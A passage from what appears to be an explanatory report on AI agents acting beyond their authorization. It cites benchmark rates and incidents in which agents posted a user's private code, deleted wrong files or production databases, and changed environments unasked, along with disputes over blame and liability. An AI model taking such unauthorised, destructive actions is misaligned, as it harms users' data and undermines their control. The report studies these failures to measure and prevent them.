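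The prompt's wording also affected how often Claude Code went beyond what the user had agreed to. In the paired jobs, it never did so when the prompt had a section listing what was agreed, but it did so 17.1% of the time without that section. Real users seldom write such a list, so a test that includes one can make an agent look safer than it is in ordinary use.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader test, covering work such as travel, shopping and office tasks. The researchers developed its 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right answer but also posts the user's sensitive code on the forum without being asked.

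The study ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, for 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. The rate was lowest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 10.5%, and highest for GLM 5.3, at 26.6%, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Overall, higher reasoning effort made almost no difference to the rate.

Agents exceeded their authority in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% under malicious instructions. They did so in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% of the others. The simulated user refused any unauthorised action that an agent proposed, which may explain part of this difference. More cautious agents may also be more likely to consult the user.

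These rates don't measure the chance of losing a database, because some of the unauthorised actions were harmless, such as adding a reaction to the user's own code change. The tasks also came from known failures, and the researchers deliberately left the forbidden action available instead of blocking it with permissions. But agents were about as likely to exceed their authority when the action would cause direct harm (17.9%) as when it wouldn't (20.8%), so they can't be relied on to be much more careful when the stakes are high.

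*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) includes a type of task in which an agent has to delete a file that the project no longer needs. Some agents removed the wrong file without checking which parts of the program still used each one. In file-management tasks, agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases. In tasks that involved running commands, agents changed the working environment without being asked in up to 53% of runs, for example by installing software or switching to another version of the code. Both figures are the worst results reported, not averages.

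Of the 150 cases in another collection, *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), 51.3% involve deleting, wiping or truncating something and 58.0% involve targets outside the task, and a case can belong to both groups. In one deletion case, a script empties a log file that already contains entries. The researchers took the cases from the top of a ranking of candidates, so the percentages don't measure how often agents do these things.

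### Newer models and wider use

Newer models are clearly better at resisting planted instructions, but the evidence that they take fewer unrequested actions is much weaker. The failure rates that Qu and colleagues published in May 2026 can't be compared with those that Zhang and colleagues published in October, because the two studies used different tasks and defined failure differently. A fair comparison would run several generations of one model in the same harness on the same tasks, preferably new ones that none of the models could have seen in training.

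The incidents don't show a clear improvement either. Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026, and the newer Opus 5 reportedly cleared another production database in July. Two cases are too few to estimate rates, but they show that a newer model can still make this kind of mistake.

Even if each task becomes safer, the total damage can grow. With the same symbols as before, it grows from one year to the next if

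$$\frac{N_2}{N_1} > \frac{p_1}{p_2}.$$

If every user of the worst configuration in Zhang and colleagues' test switched to the best one, the rate of unauthorised actions would fall from 26.6% to 10.5%, or by a factor of about 2.5. The number of unauthorised actions would still rise if people then gave agents more than about 2.5 times as many tasks. Growth on that scale is plausible, since 46% of organisations in the Cequence survey were already extending agents across several departments. People may also give a more reliable model riskier work and wider permissions, so each mistake could destroy more.

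### Was an agent involved at all?

An incident also belongs in the count only if an agent caused it, and it isn't certain that an agent caused the Swedish reality show The Challenge Sverige to lose its edited season.

On 14 October 2026, Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that the production company Mastiff had let an AI agent into its server and that the agent had deleted the finished episodes. Örn (2026), *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, summarised the story for the news service Omni under a headline stating as fact that an AI agent had erased the season. The broadcaster, TV4, had confirmed only a technical failure and said it didn't know about any AI. But its own news department repeated the claim at first, according to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*.

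Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment and referred questions to TV4, according to The Insider. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no "independently acting" AI agent was involved and that most production companies now use AI in their work. Her statement left open the possibility that a person had deleted the season while using an AI tool. At about 15:00 that day, TV4 announced that its investigation had found that human error at Mastiff, not AI, caused the deletion.

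Some coverage did not fully reflect TV4's later finding. Digital Trends wrote that Lindqvist had not ruled out AI entirely, which fits her earlier statement better than that finding. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* gives TV4's conclusion in the text but not in the headline. Five days after the first report, Priestley (2026) put the denial in the headline, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*.

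Neither side has published evidence that outsiders can check. Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous, and TV4 reached its conclusion within hours and kept the details private. A server log showing which account deleted the files, and which program was using that account, could settle the question. Until somebody publishes one, the season shouldn't count as a confirmed deletion by an agent. A database built from the first headlines on 14 October would probably have included it.

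### Whom people blamed

Nobody disputes that an agent was involved in the PocketOS and Amazon incidents, but the parties disagree about who should have prevented the damage. Each has tended to emphasize a factor that someone else controlled.

| Party | Where it put the blame | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Crane, after the PocketOS deletion | Cursor's agent, and Railway's tokens, API and backups | The token stored on the machine, and whether PocketOS kept a recent copy elsewhere |
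| Railway, after the PocketOS deletion | An agent that used a token with full access to the account | The page for creating tokens, and an API that deleted volumes at once |
| Amazon, after the Kiro outage | An engineer's misconfigured role | The role, the rule on peer review, and Kiro itself |

Many programmers blamed Crane. In a Hacker News discussion, one wrote that "the blame is entirely on the author" because he had decided to run agents without checking how Railway worked. Others objected to his tone and complained that he had accepted no responsibility. Several pointed out that a company should keep a backup with a different provider whether or not it uses AI.

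Some commenters defended him. One argued that customers could reasonably expect Cursor to stop destructive operations because it had advertised safeguards against them. Another said that everyone has to trust suppliers at some point, since customers can't inspect how Amazon protects their files. Others criticised Railway for issuing such a powerful key without a clear warning. These are opinions from people who chose to comment, and the thread contains mistakes. For example, one person suspected that PocketOS didn't exist, until others found its website.

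The more useful part of the discussion was about what Railway could have done. Crane had complained that the API never asked for confirmation. One programmer asked where anybody would type "DELETE" in a request sent by software, and another thought the agent would have answered yes. A third described an API he had built, which responds to a dangerous request with a list of what it would delete and a one-time code. It changes nothing until the caller sends back the code, which works only for that list. A person could review the list, but an agent that receives the code could return it without asking anyone. To prevent that, the code would have to go to the account's owner by another route.

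A more cautious agent, a narrower token or a delayed deletion would each have let Crane keep his data, so it doesn't help much to ask which single failure caused the PocketOS deletion. Only PocketOS could have found the forgotten token in that file. But Railway could protect all its customers, including careless ones, with one change to its API, which it has since made. That is a good reason to expect more from the provider even if the customer was careless.

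Amazon attributed the damage to "user error, not AI error". A person with the same role might have been able to do the same damage, but that would show only that the role was too broad, not that Kiro made a sensible choice. Amazon is responsible either way, because it sells Kiro and employs the engineer.

In 2026, agents that laboratories were testing entered outside systems, as in the July attack on Hugging Face. These incidents raise a separate question, because the victims had not given the agents any access.

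### Who might have to pay

If Crane sought compensation from Cursor or Railway, the outcome would depend largely on his contracts with them, not on whom the public blamed. Software suppliers' terms commonly exclude or limit payment for lost data, so a supplier could make a serious mistake and still owe little. The car rental firms whose bookings disappeared were customers of PocketOS, so their most direct claim would probably be against PocketOS, even if its suppliers had contributed to the loss.

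An AI agent can't pay compensation, and it isn't an agent in the legal sense. Zhang and colleagues quote the American Law Institute's definition of agency, in which one person agrees to act for another and under that person's control. The definition requires two persons who both consent, and a language model isn't a person in law. Zhang and colleagues use the definition to explain why an agent should stay within its instructions even when exceeding them does no harm. They also note that a professional user may be held responsible for what their agent does.

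Heads of security already expect to be held responsible for what agents do. In Trellix's survey, 92% said their accountability for insider incidents had grown during the year, and 69% worried about their own liability. Help Net Security points out that an agent can use delegated credentials to make decisions that no person individually approved, which leaves it unclear who is responsible for the result. A company can reduce that uncertainty by naming a person responsible for each agent's access before the agent starts work and recording what that person authorised.
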